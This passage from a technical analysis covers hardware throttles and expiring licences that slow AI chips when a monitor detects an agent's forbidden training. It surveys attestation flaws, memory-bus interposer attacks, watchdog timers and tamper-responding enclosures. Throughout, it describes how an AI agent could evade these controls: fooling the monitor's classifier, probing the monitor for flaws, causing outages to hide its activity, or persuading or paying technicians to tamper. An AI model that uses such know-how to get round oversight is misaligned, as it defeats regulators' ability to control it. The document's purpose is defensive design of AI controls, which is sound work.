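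Researchers disagree about how serious this is. The flaw has an official severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for the Fabricked attack on AMD's enclaves. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. *TEE Anchor* (2026) treats the flaw as less serious because it assumes that only a physical attack can expose the necessary keys. Under that assumption, diversion matters only if it leads to a machine that an attacker can physically reach. Foreshadow and Skyfall make the assumption look optimistic, because both extracted secrets using software alone. But the paper's remedy, an endorsement from the organisation the machine belongs to, would be useful to a regulator even if the assumption is wrong.

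The most promising defense against relay is to attest after the handshake, once the final keys exist. In March, Sardar (2026) knew of no attacks on that arrangement, although its formal analysis was still in progress. The draft standard was withdrawn in July. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, the charter of the IETF's working group on attested TLS, requires fresh evidence for each connection and formal analysis alongside the specification. By late September, the group had adopted only a document on goals and use cases. Two rival protocols, one attesting during the handshake and one after it, were still individual proposals.

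This research is mainly about clients who might send secrets to the wrong server. A throttle's verifier has fewer secrets to lose, but it could accept valid evidence from a machine that isn't doing the agent's work. An operator with its own data centre is more likely to cause this than an agent confined to its virtual machine, because the operator controls the network and has physical access to the machines. The agent would normally control neither the network nor an attestation key.

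The H100's device identity certificate helps because a regulator could register every chip in the cluster and demand a report from each. But someone would have to compile that register, and participants in the IETF's discussions have asked how a relying party would obtain the legitimate identifiers. Even if every registered chip sent a report, the reports wouldn't reveal that the agent was using an unregistered one.

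### The approved list and the maker's key

Whoever can edit the list of approved measurements decides what passes. For the H100, Nvidia uses its keys both to certify the chip and to sign the files of approved measurements, so a regulator that relies on this check is trusting Nvidia to keep those keys safe and to approve only sound firmware. Nvidia can't supply the approved measurement for the monitor, so the regulator would need its own list and its own procedure for changing it.

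The list can fail even if nobody steals a key. In June 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-9r4w-jg96-92mv* (2026) reported a flaw in Go-Attestation, a Google software library for checking attestation evidence. The library misread part of a data format, which could let extra fingerprints into its list of trusted measurements. In August, Contrast's developers disclosed that the policies it generated didn't detect every substitution of one software image for another. Both flaws were in the checking software, which is therefore part of the throttle's trusted computing base.

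Apple publishes every production build of Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI on Apple servers, in a log that outsiders can inspect. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, users' devices connect only to servers whose measurements match the log. A regulator could require the same of the monitor's developer. A bad build could still be approved, but it would be difficult to approve one secretly.

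A genuine signature also doesn't validate the contents of the report's free field. Sardar and colleagues note that AMD's firmware signs whatever value the workload puts there, without checking it. If the monitor uses that field to announce its verdict key, the report doesn't establish that the key is hard to guess or that nobody else has a copy. This matters in practice because some AMD processors could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. None of these checks help if an attacker can forge the report itself. Mior did this through modified start-up firmware, and De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, did it on Intel TDX through a device added to the server's memory.

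### Recording what a program does

An approved program with a flaw will pass attestation even while somebody is exploiting the flaw. Some attacks corrupt the program's working memory so that it runs its own instructions in the wrong order, perhaps skipping a security check. These attacks don't change the program's code, so its fingerprint remains correct.

Control-flow attestation can detect this. Whenever the program jumps to another instruction, calls a function or returns from one, the device records where the program came from and where it went. The device signs this log along with the usual measurements, and the verifier checks whether the approved program could have followed that path.

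Caulfield and colleagues describe the drawbacks of recording a program's jumps. A device can record them by adding instructions to the program, which makes it larger and substantially slower, or by using special hardware, which is expensive for a small chip. The log also grows quickly, so a device that stores all of it soon runs out of memory. The device can instead compress the log into a single running fingerprint, but the verifier then has to know every valid path in advance, which is often infeasible.

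ACFA uses a small hardware monitor beside the processor of a simple microcontroller. The monitor logs the program's control flow in memory that no software can change. The device sends a slice of the log when a timer expires, when the log is full, and when the program finishes or the device restarts. Each slice covers everything since the previous one, so malware that redirects the program can't escape notice by removing itself before the next check. The design assumes that the attacker may control all the ordinary software and the network but can't attack the device physically. This fits an AI agent well but an operator less well, since an operator may have physical access to the device.

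Scaling this up to a server would be difficult. For example, if one processor core makes 500 million jumps a second and each log entry takes 8 bytes, the log grows by 4 gigabytes a second. A regulator could avoid much of this logging by attesting only the monitor, or only the part of it that issues verdicts, since ACFA lets the verifier select a section of the program.

Control-flow attestation would reveal little about the agent. A neural network runs largely the same sequence of instructions whether its output is harmless or dangerous, because the difference lies in the numbers it computes. The same is true of a monitor that uses a language model as its detector, so an agent that fools the detector with well-chosen words leaves a normal control-flow log.

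Continuous attestation, which repeats attestation throughout a run, shortens how long a compromise can go unnoticed, provided that the machine takes new measurements each time. Its main drawback on a large cluster may be false alarms. If 10,000 chips each report every ten minutes, the verifier receives 1.44 million reports a day. Even if only one report in a million failed for innocent reasons, the verifier would get more than one false alarm a day. ACFA also pauses the attested program until the verifier confirms each report. A sensor can probably tolerate these pauses. The cluster's monitor could too, but pausing the agent's chips 144 times a day would waste some of the company's computing power.

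### When evidence is missing or late

Attestation supplies evidence but cannot slow a chip, so another component has to act on that evidence. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues similarly argue that, for AI agents, a successful attestation is only one input into governance because it doesn't show that anyone can still intervene. Caulfield and colleagues call ordinary attestation passive because it only supplies evidence, and they build on active roots of trust, hardware that guarantees a response.

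The control circuit also needs a rule for when no report arrives, since whoever controls the host can stop the reports. Earlier control-flow designs treat a missing report as a sign of compromise, on the assumption that an uncompromised device would have answered. A throttle should likewise slow the chips, as the one on the rented cluster already does when no verdict arrives.

A verifier should treat incomplete evidence as missing. One of the August advisories for Cocos AI concerned a verifier that could accept reports whose field linking the evidence to the connection was empty or absent. A report that arrives after its nonce has expired shouldn't count either, since it describes an earlier state of the machine. The verifier should send a new nonce and judge the new report.

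If the agent is well behaved, most of the gaps will have innocent causes. Networks lose messages, and Nvidia's revocation service could go down. ACFA handles lost messages by resending the report at intervals. Its strict version keeps the program paused until confirmation arrives, while a lenient version lets it resume after a time limit. The strict version suits a throttle better, because an attacker who can block messages could wait out a time limit. A throttle can also be strict without stopping the chips, since it can leave them running slowly.

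A regulator might still allow a few minutes at full speed while the verifier tries again, but the allowance should be a fixed daily total. If every interruption reset it, an agent able to disrupt the network could run at full speed indefinitely without producing a valid report.

Full speed could return automatically after an outage if a fresh report arrives and the monitor's records cover the whole gap. If the records are incomplete, somebody should investigate first, because the agent may have caused the outage to hide what it was doing. Somebody should also investigate a report with the wrong measurements, even if the next one is correct.

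## Licences that expire and how the throttle acts

If the regulator sends the agent's chips an order to slow down, the order has to pass through the network, the host's management software and the chip's driver before it reaches the circuit that sets the speed, and whoever controls any of these can drop it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) adds that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown location, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection.

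A dead-man's switch, such as the one on the rented cluster, needs no such signal, because the chips slow down when permission stops arriving. The agent could still get around the switch by forging a permission, reusing an old one, stopping the clock that times each permission, or disabling the circuit that slows the chips when a permission runs out.

### A timer that needs a signature

The best-developed dead-man's switches come from research on small connected devices such as traffic sensors and lift controllers. Many of these devices contain a watchdog timer, which restarts the device unless its software resets the timer at regular intervals. The timer restarts a crashed device, but not one that malware has taken over, because the malware can keep resetting the timer.

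Xu, Huber and colleagues, in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, closed this gap with an authenticated watchdog timer, which only a signed message can postpone. It works as follows:

1. When the device starts, a small trusted program gives the timer a period, such as one day, and the public key of the administrator's server. After that, no software can stop the timer or change its key until the next restart.
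2. The device's ordinary software asks the timer for a nonce and sends it to the server, along with an attestation report.
3. If the server approves, it signs a ticket that contains the nonce and a number of seconds.
4. The timer checks the ticket and postpones the restart by that many seconds.
5. If no valid ticket arrives in time, the timer restarts the device.

After a restart, the trusted program runs before anything else. It loads only software that the server approves, and downloads a clean copy if it has to. Xu and colleagues call the result dominance, meaning that the server can choose any code and force the device to run it within a bounded time.

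The design also avoids most of the problems of sharing hardware with an adversary. The trusted program finishes before any untrusted software starts, and in the main prototype the timer runs on its own microcontroller. Only two data wires and a reset wire connect that microcontroller to the rest of the device.

That microcontroller cost less than $3 in volume, and Xu and colleagues think a simpler version could cost less than $1. The timer has 200 lines of its own code and uses a formally verified cryptographic library of 3,600 lines, so it comes much closer to Anderson's standard of complete analysis than most parts of a throttle could. Frequent renewal needn't take much computing power either. In tests on three boards costing between about $15 and $240, fetching new tickets slowed the boards by only 0.28 to 0.64 per cent on average, even when the timer ran out every minute.

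These results assume that the attacker works remotely and can't touch the device, the hardware behaves as specified, the most critical code has no exploitable bugs, and the server is secure. As with ACFA, this threat model fits an AI agent better than an operator who can reach the hardware. The designers also assume that nobody can block the network indefinitely, which they need to repair a compromised device. A throttle could work without this assumption, since a chip that receives nothing slows down.

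A more serious limitation for a throttle is that the server signs tickets based on start-up measurements, so malware that arrives later will presumably keep getting them until an administrator notices. On the cluster, the ticket would have to depend on the monitor's verdict on what the agent is doing.

*The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) removed the need for a separate microcontroller by running the timer as software inside a trusted execution environment on a cheap processor. The earlier design did not prevent malware from putting a device into a low-power state in which the timer's clock stops, so the protected software now blocks requests for those states. The same danger applies to AI chips, particularly if the throttle works by changing clock speeds and power settings. The clock that times a licence has to keep running in every state in which the chip can compute.

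CIDER (Xu and colleagues' system) and Lazarus were both designed to guarantee unconditional recovery, but *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) shows that neither does. An attacker can easily make a device unavailable by manipulating its tickets. This is tolerable in a throttle, because a chip without a valid ticket is supposed to slow down. A worse problem is that an attacker can exploit a weakness in the trusted firmware to stop the recovery procedure from working at all, so the timer's strength depends on code that its designers had assumed was sound.

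### Roots of trust that can act

*GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) presents a design for an active root of trust, the kind of hardware ACFA relies on to guarantee a response. The trusted code always runs when a chosen event, called a trigger, occurs. The trigger can be an expiring timer, a sensor reading or a network message. On a device with a passive root of trust, by contrast, malware can discard an order before the trusted code receives it.

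The main guarantee, in the notation of temporal logic, is

G{trigger → F(PC = TCB_min)}

G means "always" and F means "at some later point". PC is the address of the instruction the processor is executing, and TCB_min is the address of the first instruction of the trusted code. So whenever the trigger occurs, the processor will later start running the trusted code, even if malware controls all the other software. The formula sets no deadline, and a throttle would need one.

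A small hardware module enforces this by watching the processor's signals. If untrusted software tries to change the program memory, alter the trigger's settings or switch off interrupts, the module restarts the device, and the trusted code runs first. It also restarts the device if anything interrupts the trusted code before it finishes. Malware can't keep interrupting the trusted code after each restart, because interrupts and direct memory access by other components are off when the device starts.

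The module added 2.3 per cent to the logic elements and 4.8 per cent to the registers of a simple microcontroller. The design also reserves 2 kilobytes of memory for the trusted code. A desktop computer checked the hardware against its formal requirements in about three seconds. Aliaj and colleagues didn't verify the trusted code, which depends on the application. They also exclude physical attacks, hardware faults and side channels.

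One example from Aliaj and colleagues is a device that always obeys a reset command from the network. This makes a stop command much more effective against an agent that controls the machine's software. But it doesn't help if the agent, or an operator on its side, can block the command before it reaches the device, a case Aliaj and colleagues also exclude. A timer inside the device avoids this problem because it doesn't need to receive a command to act.

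These results don't transfer to a whole AI chip. The microcontroller has a single core, runs at up to 16 megahertz and usually has no operating system, while an AI chip has thousands of processing elements and many routes to memory. Somebody would have to redesign the module for the AI chip and prove its properties again. A throttle may not need protection that covers the whole chip, though. If the circuit that sets the chip's speed has its own small processor, that processor could be about as simple as the one Aliaj and colleagues used. The guarantee would then cover that circuit's processor, which would be enough provided that the agent has no other way to change the chip's speed.

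### Licences for AI chips

Offline licensing applies the dead-man's switch to AI chips. Ansari reports that the RAND scheme, which cuts performance to 1 per cent, resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features of Intel's processors under licence. The think tank CNAS (2024) sketched a hardened security module that would go in all high-performance data-centre chips and could support several such governance mechanisms.

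A firmware update would be the quickest way to add expiring licences. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design in which each licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a licence number and allows a set number of clock cycles. The chip checks that the licence has the regulator's signature, names the right chip and has a higher licence number than any it has used before. It then records the licence number and adds the cycles to its meter. The meter counts down as the chip works, and at zero the chip stops until it gets another licence.

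Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version about six months. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary features: firmware signature checks, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and memory that an attacker can't easily rewrite. Two years later, Ansari still rated hardware-enforced licences as requiring R&D.

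The chip's memory may be the tightest constraint. To prevent anyone from using a licence twice, the chip could burn a microscopic fuse for each one, but it may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days. In Petrie's alternative, the chip sends the regulator a request containing random data each time it needs permission. The chip then doesn't have to keep a record of old licences, but it can't renew without exchanging messages with the regulator.

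Petrie's design is meant for smuggled and stolen chips, and it deliberately treats all kinds of work alike. To turn it into a compliance throttle, the regulator would have to decide whether to issue each licence based on the monitor's verdict. An agent confined to a virtual machine should not be able to change the firmware that runs the meter, but an agent that administers the host might be able to if it found a flaw in a signed version of the firmware.

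The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, and the company Mithril Security have demonstrated something similar in software. Their system runs an AI model inside an enclave, reports how much the model is used and includes an off-switch. It shows that metering and an off-switch can work together on existing enclave technology. But this kind of off-switch controls only the software inside the enclave, so it can't stop the same machine from running a different model outside it, and it has the same weaknesses as the enclave.

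### Thousands of switches on one chip

Petrie's later design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip, whereas firmware has a single check that an attacker has to defeat. Each block controls an essential function, such as addition in one area of the chip or the routing of data between two other areas.

When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random nonce and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner. The authority signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature and increases its allowance. The allowance falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work, which makes the chip's results useless.

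An old licence won't work, because it was signed for a different nonce. Petrie estimates that after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵. The block holds only the public key, hardwired into its circuit, so the chip has no secret to steal.

Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie puts the whole block at about 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

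10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

This uses transistors as a stand-in for area and leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licences around the chip. Petrie also expects the blocks to complicate the chip's physical design and warns that flawed blocks could stop legitimate work. Still, area seems unlikely to be the main objection.

An attacker usually needs only one attack that works, but somebody who disables one block by editing the chip still has thousands left. Having many blocks doesn't help against a flaw that they all share. An AI agent is much more likely to look for such a flaw than to edit the chip, since it can study a design in software but can't easily operate a laboratory. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs on each chip. Some blocks could use a different type of cryptography, and others could rely only on a long list of secret bits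 that the authority also holds.

The blocks also make renewal more laborious. A cluster of 10,000 chips would contain 100 million blocks, each needing its own licence. Hourly renewal would require nearly 28,000 licences a second, compared with about 1,160 for daily renewal. Every renewal also sends apparently random data out of the data centre, which Petrie acknowledges may worry operators who keep their machines off the internet. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip, but a chip with 10,000 blocks and 128-bit nonces would send 160 kilobytes.

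### How long a licence should last

When the authority withdraws permission, each chip can go on working until its current licence runs out. If a cluster of 10,000 accelerators (AI chips) has daily licences and every chip has just renewed, the agent can still use

10,000 × 24 = 240,000 accelerator-hours

With hourly licences, it can use 10,000. These are worst cases, and the average is half as much if the renewals are spread evenly over the period.

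If each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 240,000 accelerator-hours amount to about 3.5 × 10²³ operations. The accelerators would therefore perform roughly a third of the 10²⁴ operations allowed by the earlier example cap after the authority has said no.

A shorter licence limits this, but it also makes the cluster more vulnerable to outages. The table assumes 10,000 accelerators that have all just renewed and that stop completely when their licences expire. Quantities are in accelerator-hours.

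| Licence length | Possible use after withdrawal | Work lost in a 2-hour outage | Work lost in a 3-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,700 | 18,300 | 718,300 |
| 1 hour | 10,000 | 10,000 | 710,000 |
| 1 day | 240,000 | 0 | 480,000 |
| 1 week | 1,680,000 | 0 | 0 |

A chip can't distinguish an outage from a withdrawal of permission, because in both cases no licence arrives. A licence that lasts long enough to cover an outage therefore also lets an agent keep working for that long after losing its permission. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, to leave time to restore communication, and proposes satellite links or even couriers as a backup. Licences that long make sense if the danger is a smuggled chip that somebody will use for years, but they would also let an agent finish a forbidden training run that needed only one more day.

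The regulator can reduce this trade-off by also sending a stop command. If the command gets through, the chips slow down within seconds, so the licence only matters if somebody blocks the command. Several independent licence servers would also make outages rarer, so the operator could tolerate shorter licences.

False alarms are another reason for longer licences. If the authority makes one decision per renewal, with the error rate of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, ten-minute licences would produce four or five false alarms a day, hourly licences about five a week, and daily licences about one a month. A decision based on a whole day's evidence would probably also be more accurate. The monitor could still check every ten minutes, as long as the authority waited for several bad verdicts before refusing a renewal.

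A licence's length is a limit only if the owner can't collect licences in advance. An owner who has saved seven daily licences for each chip can run the cluster for a week after the regulator stops issuing them. In the firmware design, the regulator could demand attested evidence that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. With nonces, the authority could keep count of the allowance it has issued to each chip. A licence that counts clock cycles limits how much computing a chip does, but not when. A chip that sits idle for a month still has its allowance, unless somebody turns the chip off.

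### Slowing the chips or stopping them

Stopping the chips completely gives the clearest guarantee, since no more forbidden work gets done, but it also does the most damage if the alarm is false. A training run can lose all progress since its last save, and a service that people rely on goes down. Slowing the chips avoids the worst of this damage. An obedient agent then loses less to a false alarm, so it has less reason to tamper with the throttle.

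A throttled cluster keeps computing after its licence expires. At 20 per cent of normal speed, which is about what Ma and Forzani's simulated throttle leaves, 10,000 accelerators do the work of 2,000. In five days they supply the equivalent of 240,000 accelerator-hours at normal speed, as much as the agent could get in a full day before a daily licence expired. At RAND's figure of 1 per cent, this takes 100 days. If an investigation usually takes a week or more, the throttled speed matters more than whether the licence lasted an hour or a day.

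A regulator could combine the two responses. Suppose an hourly licence expires, the chips run at half speed for an hour and then at a fifth of normal speed for a day, and then they stop. After withdrawal, the agent could use at most

10,000 + 5,000 + 48,000 = 63,000 accelerator-hours

This is about a quarter of what a daily licence allows. The operator has 26 hours from the last renewal to end an outage before the chips stop altogether.

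When one of Petrie's security blocks stops, the chip produces wrong answers instead of slowing down. However, the allowance counts operations, so the authority could slow the chip by rationing the allowance. If it issued only enough for two minutes of work in every ten, the chip would average a fifth of its normal speed. Engineers would have to make the chip pause between rations with its work intact.

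Warning a device before it restarts involves a similar trade-off. Each ticket in Xu and colleagues' system states how many seconds it adds, so the device knows when it will restart and can save its work first. Their server can also issue a shorter ticket that lets the device run until a convenient moment. An honest operator would want this warning on the cluster, but it would also tell an agent that had broken the rule exactly how long it had before the restart.

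Slowing the AI chips will slow the agent's model if it runs on them. But programs the agent has already launched on the servers' ordinary processors will continue at full speed, including any that are searching for a flaw in the monitor. A throttle therefore needs to limit those processors as well, or cut the machines off from the monitor, as Guillotine's stricter isolation levels would.

### When permission can't arrive

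When a throttle can't get a verdict, it fails closed if it slows or stops the chips, and fails open if it lets them continue. A dead-man's switch fails closed by design.

If a throttle fails closed, anyone who disrupts the licence server can disable every cluster that depends on it, and an attacker who destroyed all copies of the authority's signing key would disable the chips permanently. Petrie lists both threats and treats protection against blocking legitimate use as one of the design's security goals. With small devices, this kind of failure affects one building at a time, but a national licensing system would make a large share of a country's AI chips depend on the same few servers.

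Xu and colleagues propose a compromise called safe mode. If a device can't reach its server, it loads a protected, minimal version of its software. A lift can then keep carrying people while its network connection and remote diagnostics stay off. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* extends the idea with a redesigned system that first checks whether the cause is a network problem or an attack on the device, then does only the minimum work needed to stay useful. Under a network attack, availability rose from 1.66 per cent in the Lazarus system to 99.95 per cent in the redesigned one. That figure counts time in the minimal mode as time available, so the device was not necessarily doing its normal job.

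The equivalent for the cluster might be a short list of approved programs that may run without a current licence, for example to save work or to keep a hospital's diagnostic model running. The chips would need a trustworthy way to recognise those programs, which is much harder than counting operations. The operator would also have a strong incentive to seek exemptions for its agents, and the case for exempting an agent becomes stronger as more people depend on its work.

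### Who decides to renew

All these mechanisms carry out a decision that somebody else makes. In a footnote, Petrie puts the choice of whom to authorise out of scope and suggests that domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement could make it. The firmware design also doesn't specify the licensing body, though Petrie thinks it probably shouldn't be the chip maker, which might approve licences to avoid bad publicity. Xu and colleagues assume the server is secure. Huber and colleagues do too, and they treat detecting a compromised device as a separate problem.

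A switch that works correctly can therefore still act on a corrupted verdict. If the agent disguises forbidden training well enough to fool the classifier, the authority will sign the licences, and all 10,000 blocks on each chip will verify them and correctly extend their allowances. The redundancy that protects against attacks on the circuits doesn't prevent this, and neither does requiring several signatures if every signatory relies on the same monitor's report.

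Short licences make this problem harder in one way. A cluster with hourly licences needs 168 decisions a week, too many for people to consider carefully, so software will make nearly all of them, and software is the component that the agent has the best chance of deceiving. A regulator could instead have people examine the evidence and approve a budget once a week, which the monitor would release an hour at a time. If the agent deceived the monitor but couldn't reach the key that signs the budget, it could use at most 1.68 million accelerator-hours before the next weekly review.

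## Protection against people who can touch the hardware

Most of the defences so far work only while nobody opens the machine. The threat models for the authenticated watchdog timer, ACFA and GAROTA all exclude an attacker who can handle the device. But people work in the data centre, and some of them may have their own reasons to remove the throttle. Excluding physical attacks would be safe if the agent on the rented cluster were the only adversary, since software can't physically tamper with the device.

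### Who would open the machine

The operator has the clearest motive, because a slowed cluster costs it money. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) lists computer owners among the likely attackers of their own machines' enclaves when those enclaves protect things like licences. A company that rents its cluster would need help from the cloud provider's staff because it never enters the building, but a company with its own data centre would need no outside help.

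An AI could get a technician to tamper with the throttle by persuading them that it does harm, paying them, or issuing a false work order, though this is conjecture. De Meulemeester and colleagues list the ways an attacker might reach a server: rogue technicians, administrators or contractors, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel access. In each case, a person decides to attack. The closest documented behaviour by AI systems is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents recruited other agents on their message board.

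DDRop, an attack that De Meulemeester and colleagues published in September 2026, requires a person to make only one brief visit to the server. The attacker then works entirely in software, using control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware. An administrator agent might already have much of that control.

### Four attacks on the connection to memory

A server's main memory sits on removable modules outside the processor, so an enclave's data leaves the protected chip and crosses the circuit board. Someone with physical access can insert a small board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module. A passive interposer only records the encrypted traffic, while an active one interferes with it.

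| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Limited access to the motherboard, and privileged software | Under 50 euros | Secrecy and integrity of SGX and SEV-SNP, on the older DDR4 memory |
| WireTap (October 2025) | Access to the server, or to its parts before delivery | About $1,000 | Secrecy of SGX's attestation key, on DDR4 |
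| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Access to the server, and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of the attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and of signing keys in SEV-SNP machines, on current DDR5 memory |
| DDRop (September 2026) | One brief visit, and control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware | $159 in parts | Integrity of TDX and trust in its attestation; freshness of memory in SGX and SEV-SNP too, on DDR5 |

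*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, and shows that hobbyists could carry out the attack for less than $1,000. The attack takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). DDRop's $159 leaves out research and assembly labour, which presumably cost far more than the parts.

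WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks that exploit deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same place in memory always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can recognise repeated values. WireTap used this to extract the key that signs an SGX machine's attestation reports (The Hacker News, 2025). In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues did the same on newer, fully updated machines. With one stolen key, they could sign a report for software that was not running in an enclave. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran work on a GPU without the protection that the attestation certified.

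A stolen key would be a serious problem for a throttle because the key can be used on other machines. An operator who extracted a key from one server could produce reports for any number of altered monitors, unless the verifier accepted reports only from registered processors and detected when several monitors were using the same processor's key.

DDRop is an active attack that can forge attestation without stealing a key. The attacker starts a virtual machine with any software inside and changes the recorded measurement to that of an approved program. Intel's hardware then signs a valid report containing the false measurement. For example, a monitor that approved everything could pass as the regulator's own.

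TDX has two memory-protection modes. In the default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could also read another virtual machine's memory by switching that machine into a debugging mode. The stricter mode prevents tampering between machines with different encryption keys. A regulator that insisted on the stricter mode could still receive a forged report, however, because the attacker changes only the record of its own machine.

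Passive DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down to work with second-hand laboratory equipment, which made them easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed, so a regulator can't rely on a change in performance to detect it.

### The missing property: freshness

DDRop works because the memory encryption in these products doesn't guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version written there, a property called freshness. The interposer drops a write, so the old data stays in place, and the processor decrypts it without detecting a problem.

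Suppose the monitor detects forbidden training and tries to change its stored record from "no violations" to "violation". If that write never reaches the memory, the monitor will still read "no violations" when it prepares its next verdict, and it will sign a favorable one even though nobody has altered its code or learned its key.

The original SGX did provide freshness. It kept a version number for each block of protected memory, more version numbers to protect those, and so on up to a few counters inside the processor, where an interposer couldn't reach them. Old data failed the check because its version number was out of date.

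*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why Intel gave this up. Each extra level of version numbers lets the tree protect eight times as much memory. But the tree itself takes up memory, and the processor has to fetch numbers from several levels to check a single piece of data. According to Chuang and colleagues, protected memory grew from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, about 2,000 times as much, which would have taken four more levels. Cloud customers wanted to run whole applications inside enclaves, so Intel removed the tree.

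According to Johnson and colleagues, the server version is still meant to protect secrecy, integrity and freshness against software attacks. Against someone with hardware access, it doesn't protect integrity or freshness, and it protects secrecy only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once instead of observing it as it changes. An agent without a human helper is a software attacker, so in principle the change gave it no advantage.

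Repairs have been partial. Intel and AMD added software defences after a 2024 attack called BadRAM, but the same researchers defeated them with a second attack, Battering RAM, using about $50 of hardware, according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Two research designs would restore freshness in future machines. In *SecScale* (2024), Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi let the processor use data before it has finished checking it, and report that their design runs 10 per cent faster than the nearest alternative. *SecDDR* (2022) authenticates the traffic between the processor and the memory module. This requires modules that hold secret keys, so the throttle's trusted computing base would also include the maker of those modules.

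A regulator could avoid much of the problem by keeping the monitor small. A program that counts operations and checks signatures may need only a few megabytes of memory, which can fit on the same chip as its processor. An interposer would then have no external connection to intercept. A monitor that relies on a large language model needs far more memory and would remain exposed.

### Outside the threat model

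Intel and AMD don't dispute that these attacks work. In reply to WireTap, Intel said that its memory encryption does not cover an attacker with physical access, and advised customers to keep servers in secure buildings. It did not plan to list the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position for the newer machines. AMD likewise ruled out repairs in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a notice that credits De Meulemeester and others with reporting an attack on the motherboard.

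The researchers reply that the makers' exclusion doesn't match how customers use the products. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can reach the servers. Chuang and colleagues found services that chose enclaves so that users wouldn't have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join from any location if their machine attests correctly. In one such network, a dishonest operator could have used the attack to trade ahead of other people undetected.

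The makers' position is reasonable for ordinary customers, such as a hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine from a large provider and can rely on the provider's guards. Intel had also disclosed the weakness years before the attacks. But when a throttle runs in a data centre that the operator owns, the operator controls the hardware and has a motive to attack it. A regulator that relied on these enclaves there would be using them for a purpose that the makers have explicitly excluded.

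Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in a trustworthy data centre, or accepting only individual processors known to be in one. Either would help with the rented cluster, because the cloud provider guards the building and doesn't run the agent, but not if the operator owned the building. A remote location check also depends on a secret key in the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted that key could fake the chip's location.

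### Seals, sensors and erasure

If the building's security can't be trusted, the device needs its own protection against tampering. A tamper-evident device shows afterwards that somebody opened it, for example through a broken seal. A tamper-responding device detects the opening as it happens and erases its secrets or disables itself.

FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, grades them on four levels. It covers much besides physical protection, including software and user authentication, but these are the main physical requirements:

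| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial-grade components |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that leave evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of unprotected secrets when somebody opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, immediate erasure, and protection against abnormal temperature, abnormal voltage and induced faults |

The IBM 4765 is a secure coprocessor, a small computer in a sealed module that plugs into a server and handles keys for customers such as banks. It was certified at the highest level of FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. The card destroys its keys if its sensors detect an attack, such as penetration, radiation, or abnormal temperatures or voltages. A card like this could hold the key used to sign the monitor's verdicts, and perhaps run a simple monitor.

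Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, all from IBM or the company Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but this is only somewhat reassuring, because makers of such hardware publish little about how it works, and Anderson's objection to relying on failed attacks applies here too. In 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, extracted keys from an earlier IBM coprocessor through a flaw in its software. They didn't open the enclosure, so its sensors had nothing to detect. That kind of attack would be much easier for an AI than a physical one.

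### Sealing an AI chip

The flexHEG proposal would put the AI chip and its guarantee processor inside a secure enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough if the device only certifies what the chip has done. If the device also has to limit what the chip may do later, as a throttle does, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can remove the limit.

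A conductive mesh in the enclosure wall could detect a breach, because cutting it changes its electrical properties. Other sensors could detect radiation, lasers, and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. A battery would keep the sensors running if someone unplugs the machine. Several independent sensors could each trigger the response, so disabling one wouldn't prevent it.

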